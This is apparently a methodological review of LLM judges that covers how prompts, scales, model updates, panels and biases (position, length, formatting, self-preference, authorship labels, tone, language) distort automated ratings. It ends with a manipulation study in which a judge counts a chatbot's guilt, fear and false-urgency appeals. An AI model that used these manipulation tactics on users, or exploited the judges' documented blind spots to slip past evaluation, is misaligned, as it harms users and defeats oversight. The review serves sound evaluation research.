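Camuffo and colleagues asked judges to compare the same two business models under different prompts, with 20 answers per prompt. Asking which was "more likely to succeed" or "a better idea" gave nearly identical results, while asking which was "better written" shifted the preference by 12–13 percentage points. The role assigned to the judge had a much larger effect. When asked which business would succeed, judges given the role of an environmental activist differed from those given the role of an investor by 69 points and from those given the role of a founder by 85.

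Some of these shifts may be correct responses to the prompt, although Camuffo and colleagues treat them all as instability. Writing quality and commercial promise are different constructs, so a good judge should sometimes give different answers about them. The role prompts kept the question the same but told the judge to answer from a particular viewpoint. The rewordings that preserved the meaning are a better test of stability. Replacing words with synonyms moved the result by only 3 points, but restructuring the clauses moved it by 8 to 28 points compared with the other versions. All of these figures come from a single pair of texts, so they show that the effects can be this large, but not how large they usually are.

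*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, found smaller effects. It combined ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with three levels of prompt detail and four scales. Each of the 120 combinations rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. These ratings were compared with the average rating of 10 people for sentiment and 15 for toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 7. Averaged over all combinations, the judges' average ratings differed from the human average by only 0.11 points. Changing only the prompt's level of detail moved a judge's average by 0.05 points for sentiment and 0.15 for toxicity. The effect on ratings of manipulation and empathy is probably closer to that for toxicity, because people also disagree more about them than about whether a sentence is positive.

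Prompt detail also changed the kind of mistakes that judges made. In a second task, the same ten models decided whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions matched the correct answer. Accuracy was 96.6% with the shortest prompt and 96.0% with the longest, but the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. Out of 12,000 verdicts, wrongly rejected answers rose from about 76 to 226, while wrongly accepted ones fell from about 330 to 249. A team that looked only at accuracy would miss this shift. The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted the judges' own verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the 60 setups in this task agreed.

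Gunes and colleagues tested every combination of label descriptions, short clarifying notes and labelled examples. Adding just one of these gave most of the improvement, and adding more sometimes lowered accuracy.

A rubric's criteria can be scored together in one prompt or each in its own prompt. Camuffo and colleagues had GPT-5 score one business description on ten criteria, 30 times each way. The scores differed significantly on eight of the ten criteria, by up to about 10 points out of 100. A study that checks replies for eight manipulative cues could get different results from one long prompt than from eight short ones.

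### Changing the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Both groups could use fractions, so the scales differed only in range. The table shows how well the average human and average model ratings agreed, measured by the intraclass correlation. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure falls when one group rates consistently higher than the other.

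| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best scale overall, but the evidence for preferring it to 0–100 is weak, because the pooled difference is only 0.013 and each of the six kinds of item has just 25 examples. The low result for 0–10 may come from the human raters rather than the models. The models agreed with each other slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales, while agreement among the six male raters fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10. The 0–10 scale also did best on MT-Bench, the only set of chatbot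 answers.

Individual models also changed their ratings between scales. After conversion to a common range, agreement between a model's ratings on the three scales averaged 0.949 for toxicity but only 0.740 for MT-Bench. Part of that inconsistency is probably random, because the models ran at a temperature of 1 and ratings of MT-Bench answers vary between runs even when the scale stays the same.

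Vaugrante and Hagendorff found one scale clearly worth avoiding, which runs from −3 to 3. Judges who used it to rate toxicity gave scores that were 0.31 points too high on average, after conversion to the 1–7 scale, probably because 0 suggests "neutral" when the midpoint was supposed to mean moderately toxic. Detailed descriptions of the points on the scale reduced the error. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average by as much as 0.93 points. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the largest such shift was 0.29 points and the average shift was 0.07. The same problem could affect ratings of manipulation, which also runs from none to a lot and has no natural opposite.

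### Changing or updating the model

The choice of model had the most consistent influence in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, because each model tended to rate either too high or too low on both sentiment and toxicity. No model was best throughout. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with people on toxicity in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, but ranked ninth out of ten in two others. A model that did well in someone else's validation may therefore do badly with a different prompt.

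Two models with similar accuracy can still produce different results. On the exam questions, GPT-5.6 Terra was right 95.6% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 94.1%. But 97% of Gemini's errors were wrong answers that it accepted, compared with 41% of GPT's. Gemini would therefore overstate the share of correct answers by 5.6 percentage points, while GPT would understate it by 0.8.

A new version of the same model can shift ratings too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score student essays, including 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. The average score changed in all five pairs, by up to 133 points.

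If the provider updates the model after a team has rated its control group but before it rates its treatment group, the resulting shift in ratings could look like an effect of the treatment. Sunkavalli also lost Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge partway through, when the provider stopped offering it.

Regularly scoring a fixed set of texts can reveal such changes. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version shifts, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100.

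### Averaging runs and panels of judges

Averaging helps only to the extent that errors are independent. Suppose that *k* ratings of an item have errors of the same typical size, and that any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*. Then

error variance of the average = (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *k*) × error variance of one rating

If the errors in five ratings are independent, averaging the ratings reduces the error variance to 20% of that of a single rating. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 68% (0.6 + 0.4/5), which makes the typical error 18% smaller. Averaging over an unlimited number of judges would still leave 60% of the variance.

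Repeated runs of one judge share its misreadings of the rubric, so their errors are highly correlated unless most of the error is random. Sunkavalli found that averaging runs made scores more stable but not more accurate. Different models should do better, but their errors overlap as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The errors of two models correlated at 0.39 on average. Kohli converts this into a number of independent judges:

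effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, since the average correlation was 0.39 for such pairs and 0.44 for pairs from the same company. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same answer. Kohli also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 350 models and found that models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

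The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 67.5% for the average member and 71.8% for the best member. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a team that doesn't know which judge is best, but one model may do just as well if the team has enough human ratings to identify the best judge.

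Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results for panels look better because they compared each panel with the average single judge. Averaging three different models reduced bias by 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity when all three used the same prompt and scale, and by 37% and 35% when the prompts and scales could also differ. Some models rated too high and others too low, so their biases partly cancelled out. Panels of more than three judges did little better.

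Judges can also all agree and be wrong. In Kohli's test, all nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Judges can miss the same false claim in fact-checking too, and *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this by checking risky approvals against sources.

### What to fix and record

Researchers should settle the following before rating the full dataset, and report all of it:

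- the provider, the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and the reasoning effort
- the full prompt, including any assigned role and examples, and how many texts and criteria it covers at once
- the range of the scale and the meaning of its points
- the number of runs per item, how often they disagreed, and the rule for combining them

Reasoning effort is on the list because the evidence about it is mixed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that it made no difference to accuracy on the exam questions. Camuffo and colleagues found that GPT-5's average score in a comparison of two business plans rose from 54.6 to 65.0 when it reasoned more.

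Camuffo and colleagues recommend at least three wordings of the prompt and ten runs of each for a single-label task. For the almost 100,000 decisions in the DeepMind policy experiment, that would mean nearly three million ratings. A few hundred items would be more realistic, ideally ones that people have also rated, so that the team can see which wording is most accurate as well as how much the wordings differ. The team should choose the main prompt before looking at the experiment's results, since it could otherwise pick whichever one produces a significant effect.

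The same model version should rate the outputs from all conditions in the same period, in random order. If the provider withdraws that version halfway through, the simplest solution is to rate everything again with its replacement. For short ratings, this is usually less work than finding a way to make the old and new ratings comparable.

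## Experiments that reveal biases in judges

A judge with stable ratings may still base them on the wrong features of a reply, such as its length. To test for this, researchers change one feature that shouldn't matter, keep everything else the same, and count how often the verdict changes.

Suppose a team suspects that length affects an LLM judge's empathy ratings of 100 chatbot replies. It adds neutral filler to each reply, and the judge labels both versions as empathic or not. If 15 verdicts change to "empathic" and 5 change to "not empathic", the flip rate is 20% and the net shift towards "empathic" is 10 percentage points. If the judge rates the unedited replies again and changes 6 verdicts, 3 in each direction, chance accounts for some of the flips but none of the net shift. Both numbers are worth reporting, because a net shift moves the average rating, while flips that cancel out mostly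 add noise.

How often a judge changes its verdict when answers are reordered can be a poor measure of how strongly it prefers one position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. When they swapped the order of two answers from MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 19% of pairs and MiniMax M2.7 on 18%. But Qwen clearly preferred one position, with a bias score of 0.192, where 0 means no preference, while MiniMax scored only 0.020. MiniMax's verdicts also varied more than Qwen's when the same comparison was repeated unchanged, so many of its flips were probably noise.

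It can be hard to make an edit that is irrelevant to the quality being rated. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lengthened scientific claims with phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known". Three people checked whether each edited sentence claimed more than the original. In a first batch of 46 edits, the majority thought that 67% had changed the claim. Saying that something is well known, for example, adds an assertion. Filtering out such phrases reduced the figure to 11%, but the three people still disagreed about whether explaining a term more precisely changes what a sentence claims, and the team dropped its length edits. A bias test therefore needs people to confirm that the edit did not change the quality being rated, or it may count a correct response as a bias.

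### Position

Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. It probably works as a tiebreaker. When a judge has no clear preference, a slight tendency towards one position, or towards the letter A, decides the verdict.

The audit's results fit this explanation. Across the judges that Norman and colleagues tested in both orders, the average flip rate rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, which has difficult items with objectively correct answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 8% to 25%. But it fell from just under 4% to about 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were right on more than 95% of the JudgeBench items and so had few close calls in which order could affect the verdict.

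Stronger judges generally do better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports flip rates of 32% for the very small Qwen3-1.7B and 12–15% for several MiniMax models, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and flip rate across all eight judges. Lukassen and colleagues found no position bias above their threshold in any of the five 2026 LLM judges they tested. Small and cheap models are still a risk, and rerunning them won't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias in the audit and also the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.992.

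Pairs of identical answers are too easy a test of position bias, because a judge can call them a tie. A judge is more likely to pick a winner when the answers differ slightly. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) compared five judges and found almost no position bias on identical pairs. One of the five was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a bias score of 0.125 in the audit.

The best remedy is to present each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts, although the rule for combining them matters. Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. On MT-Bench, where people could also choose a tie, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, it lowered agreement for all five judges by 1.5 to 11 points, because every tie counted as an error. Averaging the judge's scores or probabilities over the two orders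 avoids recording close calls as ties.

Studies that rate one reply at a time don't have this problem, though the order of the criteria in the prompt could have a similar effect. Shuffling the criteria for each item keeps any one criterion from always coming first.

### Length and formatting

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of what the extra words add. In ordinary text, longer answers are often more complete, so a model can learn to use length as a sign of quality. It may then overrate a long answer that is no better than a shorter one.

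Soumik isolated the effect of length with 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but contained no new facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Norman and colleagues instead used the naturally occurring answers in MT-Bench and correlated the difference in length with the verdict. Their 21 judges included all five of Soumik's.

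| Judge | Preference for the padded answer (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

Three of the judges clearly favoured padding in Soumik's test. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer by a net 6 pairs out of 50, but this could be chance unless nearly all the other pairs were ties. In the audit, no judge's correlation reached 0.011, and Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias has become a much smaller practical concern.

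The models are the same, so the explanation must lie in the tests. The answers in each of Soumik's pairs had the same content, so the judge had little except length and style to base its choice on. In natural pairs, one answer is often more accurate, and even a judge with a length bias will usually pick it. For example, a judge that picks the longer answer in 72% of pairs with equal content and the shorter in 28% would score +0.44, as Llama did. If only a tenth of natural pairs are that close, and length makes no difference in the rest, the judge's score across all natural pairs would be 0.1 × 0.44, or +0.044.

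This dilution explains much of the gap but probably not all of it. Dilution alone would shrink 0.44 to 0.011 only if just one natural pair in 40 were a close call, but Norman and colleagues describe ties as about as common in MT-Bench as wins for either answer. There is also reason to expect even an unbiased judge's choices to correlate somewhat with length. Chen and colleagues found that a program using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, can predict 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench. The audit's judges matched between 79% and 85% of those votes, excluding ties. If length helps to predict people's choices, it should also help to predict the judges' choices. The near-zero correlations are therefore surprisingly low, and they are weak evidence that a judge would ignore padding in a new study.

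Other padding tests also give mixed results. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, adding a fixed string of harmless filler produced a bias of 0.547 in Qwen3-1.7B but only about 0.13 in the MiniMax models. The 2026 LLM judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised padding instead. That may be correct when rating helpfulness, since filler wastes the reader's time, but it is a bias when rating manipulation. For single ratings, which studies with participants use more often, Chen and colleagues found that their seven judges gave slightly higher grades to longer sentences, with correlations between length and grade of 0.03 to 0.11.

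None of the debiasing strategies Soumik tested reliably reduced length bias across all the judges. The safest approach is to keep replies about the same length in every condition of an experiment. Where that isn't possible, researchers can pad and shorten a sample of the study's own replies to see whether their judge favors longer or shorter ones. Telling the judge to ignore length entirely would be a mistake, because missing content matters. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs.

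Formatting affected most of these judges more than length did. Soumik gave them the same content as plain prose and in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and bulleted lists. The preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o. To check whether formatted text is simply easier to read, two people compared 30 of the pairs. They preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time, whereas the four judges with the strongest preference chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's bias from 0.68 to 0.49. Removing the formatting before the judge sees the text is simpler and more thorough, and it loses nothing relevant when the construct is something like empathy.

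### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's answers too highly. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's is the obvious test, but it can't isolate this bias, since a strong model's answers may be better. There are several ways to separate bias from answer quality, but each is incomplete.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered the same 100 questions, and two further models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The measure is

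self-preference = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer in both orders − share where it picks a given answer in both orders when neither is its own

Only eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, while nine significantly favoured those of others and three showed no significant preference either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a self-preference of +30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a self-preference of −22.9 points.

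The baseline averages over answers from many other models, so subtracting it mainly corrects for how often the judge makes a consistent choice at all. Yang and colleagues argue that it removes general preferences for a style, but a judge that prefers bulleted lists, and also writes them, would still get a positive score without recognising its own answers. The quality scores come from two LLMs, which may have the same preferences as some of the models. Three experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs.

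Another approach is to compare a judge's ratings with those of other judges. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score all the captions, including their own. They adjusted the scores for how strict each judge was and how good each model's captions were. The adjusted scores show whether a judge rated a particular model's captions higher or lower than the other judges' scores would predict. All 12 models rated their own captions higher than predicted, and some models from the same family also rated each other's captions higher than predicted. Most of these models were small or already old by 2026, and a one-sentence caption is very different from a conversation.

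*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference without differences in writing style. Each of ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, repeatedly picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, but nearly all the other judges also rated them highly. The average self-preference was 0.18 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and 0.003 after also excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores.

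Self-preference may persist in ordinary text despite this result, because the experiment held wording constant. Chae and colleagues cite two proposed mechanisms, both of which depend largely on wording: models may recognise their own writing, or they may prefer text they find predictable, which includes text they would have written themselves. Judges also differed widely even though the average was nearly zero, in line with Yang and colleagues' finding of biases in both directions.

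A sensible precaution is to use a judge from a different company than the chatbot, as Frantzi and colleagues did. If a study compares chatbots from two companies, the judge should come from a third, or the study should use a panel. Koyama and colleagues found that a weighted panel was less biased towards particular models than individual judges were. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and taking the majority choice. None of these methods helps if the judge prefers the chatbot's style for other reasons, so researchers should still compare the judge's ratings with human ratings for each chatbot.

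### Labels, authority and majorities

A judge's rating can depend more on who it is told wrote something than on who actually wrote it. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had rated about equally, some its own and some from other models. They labelled each one "your own selection" or "another language model", and each label was false half the time.

| Actual source | Average rating with "your own" | Average rating with "another language model" |
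| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge's own model | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the rating by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "your own" label. Compared with the earlier unlabeled ratings, "your own" raised scores and "another language model" lowered them.

Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the label "Claude" raised scores from three commercial judges and "Gemini" lowered them. Researchers can avoid this by removing names and other information about the author, including places where a chatbot introduces itself. A judge may also treat a chatbot's replies as its own if a script inserts them as the judge's earlier turns in a conversation. Pasting the whole transcript as quoted text, with neutral names for both speakers,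 avoids this. A study that compares a human counsellor with a chatbot should use the same neutral name for both.

Authority cues also bias judges. Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) found that judges favoured answers attributed to an expert, then a human, then an LLM, then an unknown source. The judges didn't mention these labels in their explanations, so reading the explanations won't reveal the bias. Majority cues tell the judge which answer most people preferred. Lukassen and colleagues found that these cues affected most typed decision models but none of the 2026 LLM judges they tested, so the bias seems to be a smaller problem for current judges.

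Researchers can delete a cue that they added themselves, such as a label or another rater's score, but they can't simply delete one that is part of the reply. If a chatbot tells a participant that "most doctors agree", the judge has to rate the reply with that sentence in it, and in a study of manipulation the sentence may be exactly what the judge is supposed to detect. If the study measures accuracy, researchers can remove the phrase from a sample of replies and check whether the ratings of the remaining claims change.

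### Emotional tone

A judge's sensitivity to emotional tone is a bias when tone is irrelevant to the construct being rated. A warmer reply may deserve a higher rating for empathy, but its warmth doesn't justify a higher rating for accuracy. One likely mechanism for this bias is a halo effect, where a good overall impression raises the ratings on every criterion. A judge that rates empathy and accuracy in the same prompt could be especially prone to this.

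The size of the effect seems to depend on how strongly the tone changes. Chen and colleagues found that rewriting scientific claims in a different register, such as a more formal one, changed only 5.3% of verdicts on average. Lukassen and colleagues found that emotional rewrites had a much larger effect on typed decision models, and that LLM judges from 2026 were also vulnerable.

To test whether tone biases a judge of accuracy, researchers can write a warm and a neutral version of each reply and have people confirm that both make the same factual claims. If the ratings differ, researchers can extract the claims and give the judge only those, along with a correct answer to check them against, which removes most of the tone. This doesn't work for constructs like sycophancy, where tone is part of the evidence, so the rubric has to say which kinds of warmth count. For instance, it might count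 praise for a poor argument but not a friendly greeting.

### Language and dialect

A judge that does well in English may do much worse in another language. *BabelJudge* (2026) applied the same edits in four languages. Padding misled the judge 7.5% of the time in English but 25% of the time in Hindi. In Swahili, only 48% of the judge's verdicts stayed the same when the two answers swapped places, about what guessing would produce. The judge had no strong preference for either position, so its Swahili verdicts were mostly noise. Models learn from far more English text than Swahili text, which probably makes it harder for them to judge Swahili answers.

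These results mean that a judge that passes a bias test in one language may still be biased in another. A study in several languages therefore needs a human-rated subsample in each. Translating everything into English first is cheaper, but it can remove the politeness or warmth that the study is meant to measure, so the team would also have to check the translations.

*BabelJudge* compares languages but not dialects. A participant's dialect could also affect the ratings, because the judge reads the participant's messages as context for the chatbot's replies. To test for this with the same method, researchers rewrite only the participant's messages, for example from standard American English into Indian English, and have a speaker of the new dialect check that the meaning hasn't changed. They leave the chatbot's replies as they were, so the ratings of those replies should stay the same.

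### Judges that miss real changes

All the tests so far check whether a verdict stays the same when it should. A judge that calls every reply "not manipulative" would pass them, because padding, relabelling or translation would never change its verdict. A judge that compares two answers and always declares a tie would also pass.

Chen and colleagues therefore measured two properties:

- **Invariance** is the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same.
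- **Responsiveness** is the share of edits to the construct itself after which the verdict changes. Chen and colleagues call this construct sensitivity.

Invariance and responsiveness each mean little alone, because a useless judge can score 1 on either. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a responsiveness of 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse.

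The judge had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. For example, if a small trial without a control group found that some users of an app slept better, the judge would have to label each claim about the app as "supported" or "overstated".

| Claim | What changed | Correct verdict | Judge's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The app may have helped some users sleep better. | Original | Supported | Supported |
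| Some users may have slept better because of the app. | Only the wording | Supported | Supported |
| The app may have helped all users sleep better. | The claim covers more people | Overstated | Overstated |
| The app helped some users sleep better. | The claim is more certain | Overstated | Supported |

The judge kept its verdict after the one irrelevant edit, so its invariance is 1. It changed its verdict after one of the two relevant edits, so its responsiveness is 0.5.

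Three people independently checked 478 edits, and the team kept the 246 relevant and 96 irrelevant ones whose intended effect a majority confirmed. Seven judges then graded the claims. The researchers converted the grades into verdicts using a threshold for each judge, chosen so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after irrelevant edits. On average, 5.5% of irrelevant edits wrongly changed the verdict (an invariance of 0.945), while only 31.9% of relevant edits changed it as they should have (a responsiveness of 0.319).

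A simple way to combine the two is to subtract the share of irrelevant edits that changed the verdict from the share of relevant ones that did:

net response = responsiveness − (1 − invariance)

The net response is 0 for a judge that never changes its verdict and for one that changes it every time. The average judge in the experiment scored 0.264. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 0.478, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.072. The separate numbers are still worth reporting, because a net response of 0.3 could come from a judge that misses most real changes or from one that reacts to nearly everything.

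Judges responded to 44.5% of the edits that widened a claim's scope by strengthening a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but to only 21.0% of those that made a claim more certain by removing a hedge such as "may". All seven judges responded less to greater certainty than to wider scope. This could matter for studies of chatbots that give advice, where unwarranted certainty is often the main problem.

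The threshold explains part of the low responsiveness, because the judges would have caught more real changes if the researchers had accepted more false alarms. Most of the seven judges were also small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current judges may do considerably better. The edits were subtle changes to single sentences about one construct, whereas Soumik's judges almost always noticed when more than half of an answer was missing. Responsiveness therefore depends on the judge, the construct and the kind of edit, and a team can't assume that the figure of 0.319 applies to its own study. The irrelevant edits changed only wording, order and formatting, so the figure of 0.945 doesn't cover changes in length.

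High agreement with a benchmark's labels doesn't rule out low responsiveness to the quality the labels are supposed to record. Chen and colleagues trained programs on surface features alone, and these predicted between 55% and 67% of the labels in four public benchmarks. The designers of one benchmark, RewardBench, had tried to prevent the correct answer from being the longer one, but they overcorrected, so a program that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs.

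The test is easy to adapt to chatbot studies. A team measuring manipulation could take 50 harmless replies and make two new versions of each, one with an added appeal to guilt and one with an added neutral sentence of the same length. People who don't know which version is which confirm that only the guilt version is manipulative. The judge then rates all 150 texts, one at a time and in random order. The team should count a change in the judge's rating only if it goes in the right direction, since the basic definition of responsiveness also includes changes in the wrong direction. The added appeals should range from blatant to subtle, because a judge that catches "you'd be a terrible parent if you didn't" may still miss "your children will thank you".

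## How published studies with human participants use and check judges

Most published studies that use an LLM judge compare some of its ratings with human ones. The weak point is usually the choice of texts for that comparison. Teams check a judge on clear examples, on texts an earlier version of the judge picked out, or on fewer than 20 conversations, then apply it to thousands of texts with a different mix of cases.

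### Practice in social science journals

Desai and colleagues searched eight leading journals in political science, sociology, psychology and behavioural science for papers published between 2022 and September 2025. Out of 2,143 papers, they found 27 that used a prompted language model to measure a social concept, in a total of 50 measurement tasks. None of the 27 was published in 2022 or in any of the three sociology journals.

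For 39 of the 50 tasks, researchers compared the model's output with measurements from another source. In 30 tasks, these included human labels or survey answers, which the other 20 tasks lacked. In eight tasks, researchers used a ready-made program as the standard, such as LIWC, which counts words from fixed lists. In six of those eight, they didn't check whether the program was accurate on their texts.

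The researchers reported no validation for eight tasks across six papers, and five of those tasks produced data for the paper's main analysis. Ignorance of validation methods can't fully explain these omissions, because some teams validated one task but not another. Sultan and colleagues (2024), for example, had a model label headlines for four concepts and checked only the labels for the concept that mattered most to their research question.

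The human checks also varied in quality. In one case, people labelled 50 of 68,000 posts. If 5% of posts have the relevant feature, a random sample of 50 will contain about two or three that do, far too few to estimate sensitivity. For six tasks, the researchers didn't report how well their human raters agreed with each other. Most comparisons used percentage agreement or a measure of association, neither of which would reveal every problem with a judge. In 28 of the 42 tasks with some validation, the researchers looked at only one aspect of validity.

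Desai and colleagues mostly left out papers that measure how language models behave, which excludes many chatbot experiments. Their figures therefore describe practice in the surrounding field, up to 2025. *LLJ Cards* (September 2026) proposes a standard reporting format for LLM judges. A common format should help reviewers notice when a judge hasn't been validated, though it can't make researchers validate one.

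### The Google DeepMind manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues ran three checks on the judge in their manipulation study, and the results are hard to reconcile. The study had 10,101 participants across nine experiments, one for each combination of three topics and three countries. About two thirds of the participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, and the rest read information cards. Everyone rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation or reading, and then had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

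The judge looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means turning the participant against a group
- making participants doubt their environment
- making participants doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Akbulut and colleagues chose these eight cues from an earlier taxonomy of manipulation after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics.

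They ran the judge only on the public policy conversations because they had validated it on that kind. This restriction is sensible, but it means the study has no cue counts for finance, where the chatbot was most effective at changing participants' beliefs and behavior.

The validation data consisted of 499 replies from 271 conversations. Some came from early versions of the experiments, and others from synthetic dialogues in which a second language model played the participant. Crowdworkers gave 5,401 labels, and experts and members of the team added more. Checking 499 replies for eight cues takes 3,992 decisions, so the crowd labels average about 1.4 per decision, whereas the Alternative Annotator Test, by Calderon and colleagues, needs at least three people to rate every item.

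#### Clear cases

On clear examples, each labelled by two to five experts, the judge had an accuracy of 0.948, a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.938. If all three figures come from one pooled set of labels, about 39% of the labels must have been positive, and the judge must have wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the negatives.

The judge's false-alarm rate of 4.6% is high relative to the 8.8% of replies that it flagged for any cue under non-explicit steering. If it also flagged 4.6% of clean replies for each cue in the experiment, false alarms would account for about half of the 8.8% even in the best case, where the false alarms for all eight cues fell on the same replies.

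The real share may be much lower, because the judge could find it easier to recognize ordinary replies about rail funding or school taxes as non-manipulative than the negative examples in the validation set. The clear cases can't show whether this is true, because they contain far more manipulation than the experiment's replies. The synthetic dialogues have a similar problem, since the judge flagged cues more often in them than in real conversations.

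#### The challenge set

The challenge set contained up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The updated judge had an accuracy of 0.573 and a precision of 0.699 on these replies, measured against human labels.

Akbulut and colleagues don't report the judge's recall on this set, but the other two figures set an upper limit on it if they come from pooled labels. Out of 1,000 labels, the judge matched people on 573. Its recall would be highest if all 573 were cues that both had found. With a precision of 0.699, the judge would then have raised 247 false alarms, and the other 180 disagreements would be cues it missed, for a recall of 76%. Any matches where neither found a cue would lower that figure, so the judge would have missed at least about 24% of the cues that people found in this set.

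Experts labelled a small number of these replies, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues infer that the judge may have captured "a more stable, albeit conservative, representation of manipulative cues" than laypeople did.

The numbers are too weak to support this. Akbulut and colleagues don't say how many replies the experts labelled, but suppose it was 50 and both labels were about equally common. An alpha of 0.15 then means that the judge matched the experts on about 29 replies, and an alpha of −0.046 means that a layperson matched them on about 24. If neither agreed with the experts beyond chance, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in three. A gap of this size would need around 200 replies to be statistically significant.

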